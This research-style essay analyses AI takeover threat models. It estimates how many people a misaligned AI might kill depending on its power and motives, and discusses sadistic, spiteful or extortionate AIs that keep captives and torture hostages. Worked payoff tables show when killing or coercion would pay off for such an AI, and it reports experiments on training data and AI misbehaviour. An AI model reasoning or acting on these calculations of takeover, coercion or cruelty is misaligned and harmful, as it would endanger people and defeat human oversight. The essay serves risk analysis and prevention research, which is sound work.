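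But impatience also makes a takeover less likely. Greenblatt points out that such an AI gains less from power it will enjoy only later, and should be readier to accept a deal from humans. Thompson, however, warns that training AIs to care only about the near future could backfire by giving a powerful AI more reason to grab everything at once. Both effects can be real. If impatience cut the chance of a takeover from 20% to 10% but raised the expected share of people killed in one from 50% to 80%, the overall expected share would still fall, from 10% to 8%.

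In a race between AIs, delay also puts an AI at a disadvantage. Over time, competition could eliminate kindness if AIs that give up growth for the sake of humans keep losing to AIs that don't.

An AI that slightly prefers to spare humans might also never get around to it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, even when doing so would be easy. A company whose managers would all prefer not to destroy a rare beetle may destroy it anyway because nobody had the job of checking. Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect is unlikely for an AI running a vast industrial project, but possible.

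### Killing people to take over

Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. An AI might kill on a large scale to improve its chance of winning, or to keep power afterwards while humans could still threaten it. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people. If ten rogue AIs each had a 5% chance of being in a position where mass killing helped them, there would be a 40% chance that at least one was in that position.

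Coups usually kill a small share of a country's population, which partly persuaded Greenblatt that AI takeovers needn't be so deadly. Commenters replied that coup leaders need people to rule over and fear sanctions if they commit a massacre. An AI that could run its own economy would have neither concern. One commenter thought killing nearly everyone would benefit almost any misaligned AI that wasn't powerful enough to ignore humanity, because humans could otherwise attack it or build a competitor.

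Greenblatt answers that mass killing can also make a takeover harder. People who might have let an AI gain influence gradually would resist a massacre as hard as they could. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development, the AIs gain power gradually, and he thinks that killing large numbers of people would have hurt their chances at every earlier stage and hardly helped them at the end. An AI may also need human allies for a while. He adds that it matters how much each further death helps. Even if killing 30% of people improved an AI's chances, killing 90% might not improve them any more.

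The comparison with coups is therefore weak evidence about an AI that no longer needs people, but better evidence about one that still depends on human workers and soldiers. A dependent AI would have reason to keep most people alive until it had machines to replace them. The danger is greatest when the AI can manage without humans but can't yet be sure of defeating them.

### Whether a stronger AI kills fewer people

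Christiano expects weak AIs to kill more people for instrumental reasons than strong AIs would, because humans pose little danger to a strong AI. An AI that hates humans should instead kill more of them the stronger it is, because it can do more of the harm it wants and the human response threatens it less.

We can test this with invented figures. Suppose a weak AI that tried to kill everyone would probably fail and lose what it has, so the expected change in G is −30. An AI evenly matched with humanity would be safer without humans, so killing them would raise G by 7. Humans could neither help nor hurt a dominant AI much, so killing them would change G by at most 0.1 in either direction. The table shows ΔG + bΔD for an AI that cares a little about people, one that is indifferent and one that hates them a little.

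| Position of the AI | Cares a little (bΔD = −1) | Indifferent (bΔD = 0) | Hates a little (bΔD = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −31 | −30 | −29 |
| Evenly matched | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Dominant | About −1 | About 0 | About 1 |

None of the weak AIs attacks, and all of the evenly matched ones do. The AI's attitude to humans decides what happens only when the AI is dominant. Instrumental killing therefore rises while the AI is becoming able to win and falls after it is safe from humans, rather than simply falling as the AI gains power. The claim about haters is more accurate, since an AI that hates people a little can't act on its hatred when it is weak and has nothing to stop it when it is dominant.

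An observer who saw an AI kill people while it was evenly matched with humans would learn almost nothing about what it would do later, which makes it hard to decide whether to surrender. An AI that killed millions to win might be harmless to the survivors once it was secure, or it might have been waiting for the chance to kill them too.

The indifferent AI's total is about 0, but if it is even slightly above zero, everyone dies. It might be above zero, given the argument that survivors could build a rival superintelligence. A dominant AI can also build industry on a scale that a weak one can't, so deaths from industrial expansion rise with its power. As an AI with b = 0 gains power, hostile killing may fall while overall killing rises.

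Fewer deaths don't always mean less harm. Thompson accepts that if people can't escape an AI that taxes them, it could leave them just enough to keep them productive, and their lives could amount to slavery.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects a superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or nearly all of them. He gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of humanity, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%. Another commenter, Linch, also finds a death rate near 35% implausible and expects it to be either below 5% or above 95%.

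This needn't contradict Greenblatt, whose 35% is an average over takeovers that don't end in extinction. If a third of those takeovers killed nearly everyone and the rest killed hardly anyone, the average would be about the same.

Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. He thinks humans who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and either defeat the AI early or convince it that it had to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it loses, and in both cases deaths can then jump.

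He also compares superintelligence with airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that about half the passengers survive. The comparison fits deaths from industrial expansion better than deliberate killing. Unlike a crash, an AI that kills people to avoid shutdown can stop partway, once it is safe from shutdown. The number of people it has killed by then depends on who was able to threaten it.

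Levin says that his figures imply about 89% expected fatalities if AI takes over, far above Greenblatt's 50%. This holds only if the 63% of outcomes with few deaths are almost all worlds in which AI never takes over. If the 8% of intermediate outcomes kill half of humanity on average, the expected share killed across all outcomes is 0.29 + 0.04, or 0.33. Dividing by the 0.37 chance of the two deadlier outcomes gives 0.89.

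If 20 of those 63 points were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the figure would be 0.33 / 0.57, or 58%. If every outcome involved a takeover, it would be 33%, below Greenblatt's estimate. So the 89% mostly reflects a belief that takeovers with few deaths almost never happen. On this reading, whether Levin expects few deaths or near-extinction depends largely on whether humans keep control. Given an AI takeover, he would put a 78% chance on extinction or a tiny remnant, and 22% on everything between that and few deaths.

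MacAskill's estimate of perhaps 80% for the survival of the species overlaps with Levin's view, although it sounds like the opposite, because a few thousand people in a zoo would count as survival for MacAskill and as near-extinction for Levin. They still disagree about how most people would fare, since MacAskill also thinks that in most cases where humans lose power, people in general would be fairly content with it.

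Levin's other reason is that when current AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a confused or consciously malicious persona, and he expects some powerful AIs to fail in the same way. Such an AI wouldn't calculate how many galaxies it would lose by keeping humans alive. It might try to kill everyone even at the risk of great losses to itself. If killing everyone lowered G by 40 but the persona valued the killing itself at 50, the AI would go ahead, so the argument that sparing people would take few resources wouldn't apply.

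Greenblatt also allows for irrational AIs, but mainly ones that fail to act on a slight wish to keep people alive. Levin's malicious persona would add to the risk from active wishes to kill. If 10% of takeovers involved such a persona and half of those ended in extinction, it would add 5 percentage points to the probability of extinction given a takeover, slightly more than Greenblatt's figure for all active wishes to kill.

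How much weight this deserves depends on how long the persona lasts. Misaligned models today often return to normal behavior from one answer to the next, and an AI that inconsistent would struggle to complete a long campaign. If Vermeer is right that extinction takes sustained effort after society collapses, a brief malicious episode would be more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone, which is the intermediate outcome that Levin considers unlikely. The exception is an AI that already controls an automated army or industry, because a single order could be enough to cause extinction, and the machines might keep following it after the persona had gone.

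## When hostility would lead to lasting cruelty

Two AIs could hate humans equally strongly, both with a large b, but differ in D, the loss that each one wants. One that wants humans gone might kill everyone within a week, which would achieve its goal. If the other wants humans to suffer, it has a reason to prevent their deaths, because the dead can't suffer, and it might keep people alive for centuries.

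### How each kind of hatred treats survivors

| What the AI wants | What it does with survivors | What would end the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Humans gone | Kills them by whatever method is easiest | Extinction |
| Human suffering (sadism) | Keeps them alive and in pain | Upkeep that exceeds what their suffering is worth to it |
| Punishment of wrongdoers (retributivism) | Punishes those it blames and may leave the rest alone | The end of the sentence, if the sentence has one |
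| Frustrated preferences (spite) | Does whatever each victim least wants | Having no preferences left to frustrate |

A spiteful AI would treat people differently depending on what they wanted. It would kill someone who wanted above all to live, and keep alive someone who longed to die. If captivity made a person who had wanted to live long for death, the AI would no longer want to kill them. It could also keep thwarting people's wishes after everyone was dead, for instance by burning the libraries they had hoped to leave behind.

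Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, lists some signs of sadism without spite. Such a sadist would want to witness the suffering or be certain of it, whereas a spiteful agent could be content to know it had thwarted someone. The sadist would also ignore anything it believed had preferences but no feelings. A sadistic AI would therefore probably watch its captives closely, while a spiteful one might not watch them at all.

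How long a retributivist AI went on punishing people would depend on what it thought they deserved, and some humans set no limit. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in six countries. In the US, the UK and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed that people should create hell if it didn't exist, that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% agreed with all three.

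These answers are weak evidence of what anyone would do, because the questions were abstract, the online samples weren't representative, and the analysis covers only the 1,084 of 3,082 participants who met its criteria. But they show that an AI could find the idea of endless punishment in ordinary human opinion, as well as in scripture and horror fiction.

### When captivity is worth more than killing

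Suppose an AI would gain 10 units of value, once, from killing a group of people. If it held them captive instead, it would gain 1.5 units a year from their suffering but lose 0.5 units a year on its other goals because of the upkeep, for a net gain of 1 unit a year. After ten years, captivity would have given it as much value as killing them, and after that it would give more.

The AI can also kill the captives later, so each year it only has to decide whether to wait another year. Waiting gains it 1 but delays the 10 it gets from killing them. If it values everything about 5% less for each year of delay, waiting loses it about 0.5, which is less than it gains, so it keeps them alive. At 15%, waiting loses it about 1.5, so it kills them at once. The threshold is roughly 10%. A yearly risk of about 10% that the captives would escape for good has much the same effect as a 10% discount for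 delay.

If upkeep took more than 1.5 a year, captivity would be a loss for the AI from the start. Upkeep might be that high for an AI short of robots and electricity, but not for a dominant AI. People need only a tiny share of a dominant AI's resources, which supports the hope that it would spare them but also means that a sadistic one could easily hold everyone captive.

### Ellison's machine

The standard fictional case is Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). A military supercomputer called AM becomes conscious during a third world war, kills almost everyone and keeps five people alive underground. After AM has tortured them for 109 years, two of them realise that they can kill each other, although they can't kill themselves. The killings leave only the narrator, Ted, alive. AM can't revive the others, so it turns Ted into a soft, slow creature that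 can't harm itself, and alters his sense of time to add to his anguish.

If AM only wanted humans gone, it would have no reason to keep five captives after the war. Wanting as much suffering as possible would explain the captives, but it would not explain why AM killed nearly everyone else, since billions of prisoners would suffer more than five. AM might have killed most people while they could still fight back, and kept only as many as it could control. Or it might place little value on each extra victim, so that five satisfy it almost as well as five billion would.

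AM wants revenge for its own creation. Almost none of the people it killed had helped build it, so it must blame humanity as a group. Its treatment of Ted suggests sadism as well as spite, because it altered his sense of time even though keeping him alive against his will would have been enough to thwart him.

AM also has almost nothing else to do. It has vast knowledge but can't move freely or create, so keeping captives barely interferes with any other goal, and even a small b would be enough for AM to keep them.

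### Cruelty without hatred

An AI with b = 0 could also torture people if that helped it get something else. Suppose it threatens to torture hostages unless a city hands over its power stations, and the city refuses. Carrying out the threat would set the AI's other goals back by 4 and gain it nothing from this city. But it would also make each city that is watching 30 percentage points more likely to give in to the AI's next demand. If each surrender is worth 5 to the AI, it gains 1.5 per city on average, so torturing the hostages benefits the AI overall if at least three more cities are left to threaten.

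The torture stops being useful to the AI when it has no more demands to make, or when the remaining cities have shown that they will refuse no matter what it does. The torture can last a long time before then. An AI that has threatened a century of torture has to keep going for as long as anyone it still wants to frighten can check whether it is carrying out the threat.

An AI without enough robots might force people to work in mines and factories until machines became a better use of its resources. If a captive produces 3 units a year and food and guards take 2, the AI gains 1. Once it could produce more than 3 by spending those 2 on machines, it would have no further use for the captive, and might release them or stop feeding them. Similarly, an AI might experiment on people to learn how they respond to pain or disease. It would stop when it had its answer or could get it from a simulation,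 though a simulation detailed enough to replace a person might also suffer.

The amount of cruelty an AI uses is some evidence of its motive. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that torture in the Nazi, Soviet, Maoist and Khmer Rouge camps served to deter, interrogate and control people. But the torture often seemed to exceed what those purposes required, which suggests that the torturers also thought their victims deserved it. Likewise, if an AI injured its human workers where nobody else could see, and so badly that they produced less, neither getting more work from them nor deterring others would explain the injuries.

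The same essay describes a stranger way for an AI to be cruel without hatred. An AI that gave a religious fanatic whatever he expected might try to make his scriptures literally true by building a heaven for believers and a hell for everyone else. The suffering would be useful to the AI only as long as the fanatic wanted or expected it. That might be a very long time, since fanatics rarely change their minds and advanced technology could let him live indefinitely.

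### Extortion between powerful AIs

An AI that hates people does whatever harm it wants, while an extortionist picks the harm that its target most wants to prevent. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

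An AI could threaten to torture humans to extort another AI that cares about them. Suppose one powerful AI cares about people, and counts their painless deaths as a loss of 100 and their lasting torture as a loss of 1,000. A rival that can only threaten to kill them painlessly can demand concessions worth up to 100 to the first AI, but it can demand up to 1,000 if it can threaten torture. The rival may have no feelings about humans, and would have no reason to threaten them if the first AI didn't care about them.

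If the first AI always gave in, the rival would never need to torture anyone. But suppose the rival demands 600, and the first AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it is bluffing. The expected loss from refusing is 500, which is less than 600, so the first AI refuses. If the rival wasn't bluffing, it then starts torturing people.

Once the first AI has lost the war or nobody is left to influence, the rival gains nothing by continuing to carry out its threat. It may continue anyway if it made the threat credible by giving up the power to stop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that binding commitments could help AIs trust each other but also make threats more credible. Some commitments may be credible only because no human can intervene. So extortion could produce outcomes worse than death even if no AI wanted them. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, also thinks that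 if an AI harmed humans to carry out a threat, the result would probably be worse than death.

A law against such threats might help, but Forethought doubts that all the powerful parties would agree to one or that it would last. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) proposes giving an AI an extra, "meaningless" goal for others to threaten instead. For example, the AI that cares about people could also be made to care, just as strongly, that nobody carves a certain number on the moon. A rival could then threaten to carve the number, and if it carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. This works only if the rival believes the AI really cares about the number, and if threatening to carve it is at least as easy as threatening people.

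### How a small chance can dominate an estimate

Suppose one person's death counts as a loss of 1. If an AI takeover gives each person a 50% chance of dying, which is close to Greenblatt's guess, the expected loss from death is 0.5 per person. If people suffer a fate a thousand times as bad as death in 1% of takeovers, that adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the expected loss per person. This is twenty times the loss from death, so anyone who accepts these figures should worry mostly about the 1%.

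A ratio of a thousand follows from assuming that a year of torture is as bad as death and that each further year is as bad as the first. A thousand years of torture would then be a thousand times as bad as death.

The argument therefore rests on the ethical assumptions that a fate can be worse than death, that we can measure both on the same scale, and that suffering adds up without limit. If nothing could be more than 20 times as bad as death, the 1% would add at most 0.2, less than the 0.5 from deaths. The argument also assumes that we should multiply how bad an outcome is by its probability, even when the probability is very small. Many people are reluctant to do this because a one-in-a-billion chance could then outweigh a likely catastrophe if someone described a bad enough outcome.

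The comparison also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Suppose the loss of all future generations is 100 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today. A 25% chance of extinction then adds 25 to the expected loss per living person, more than the 10 from cruelty. But lasting cruelty could spread to future generations, or to new minds that an AI created to hurt, so counting future people doesn't settle the comparison.

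The value of the future depends heavily on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. Suppose 99% of the future's resources go to good lives and 1% to carrying out threats. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 out of 100. If the bad counts 100 times as heavily, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than an empty universe. Forethought concludes that most of the ethical views it considers are sensitive to whether threats are carried out, and that preventing this deserves effort even if it takes a lot of resources.

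### Why the chance may be far below 1%

With a ratio of a thousand, cruelty outweighs the deaths only if its probability is above 0.05%. If 5% of takeovers involved an AI that hated people, 5% of those AIs wanted suffering rather than deaths, and 10% of those kept this preference as they grew more capable, the chance of cruelty would be 0.025%. That adds 0.25 to the expected loss, half as much as the deaths. These percentages are invented, and slightly higher ones would reverse the result, so the calculation mainly shows how much the comparison depends on numbers that nobody knows.

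There are good reasons to give lasting cruelty a low probability. Buhler thinks it very unlikely by default that any agent would create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism. Ordinary training also discourages the wish to do so, and few humans have that wish for an AI to copy. Even an AI that picked up a distorted preference about humans would probably do something with them other than make them suffer. Greenblatt thinks such an outcome could make the future somewhat worse than nothing, but probably much less bad than a world that an AI had designed for suffering.

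Current models show little evidence of lasting cruelty. In the experiment by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, a model gave up a few points to lower a rival's score, which is very different from giving up resources to keep someone in pain for years.

Threats need a separate estimate because the AI making them doesn't have to hate anyone. If they added another 0.1%, the total chance of lasting cruelty would be 0.125%, and the expected loss from it would be 1.25, more than twice the expected loss from the deaths. It is unclear whether 0.1% is reasonable. *Research priorities for preventing threats* leaves open whether threats are the most likely cause of a very bad future or whether serious threats are too unlikely to matter much. Extortion seems more plausible than sadism because it requires fewer unusual preferences.

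### Whether efforts against sadism could backfire

Buhler worries that most attempts to reduce sadism, and even research on it, could spread the values and ideas that lead to it. If sadistic catastrophes are already very unlikely, drawing attention to them could easily do more harm than good. But publicity could also help by persuading people with sadistic tendencies to resist them. Buhler suggests studying what happened in the past when traits like sadism became widely known, and running surveys or experiments. Forethought reports that people are reluctant to write publicly about threats for a similar reason, since learning about threats can make them more likely.

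This worry can be partly tested in AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on different collections of text, then asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most writing about AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000, lowered the rate to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs (about 1% of the training text) raised it to 51%.

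However, the harm from the added documents didn't appear on a second set of questions, about situations the documents hadn't covered. After all the models received the same further training in safe and helpful behaviour, the model trained on the added documents misbehaved less than the one trained on ordinary text. Some other versions of the experiment did produce a lasting increase in misbehaviour. The questions tested behaviour such as deception and seeking power, which would be useful for many goals, so the results don't show whether training on text about sadism makes a model cruel.

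Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about AIs that behaved well lowered the rate from 45% to 9%, a much larger effect than removing the bad examples had. Many of these documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. If the same is true of cruelty, people who write about sadistic AIs could reduce the danger by also describing AIs that have the chance to be cruel and refuse. Developers would then have less reason to keep stories like Ellison's out of the training text.

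Reducing sadism could have bad side effects. Buhler notes that sadism might correlate with traits that make an agent less likely to survive and keep power. Removing sadism could then leave more agents competing over the long-term future, with more opportunities for conflict and extortion. Buhler also thinks that some spite, unlike sadism, may be worth keeping as protection against bullying. A developer who accepted this would need to train an AI to resist exploitation without teaching it to want anyone to suffer.
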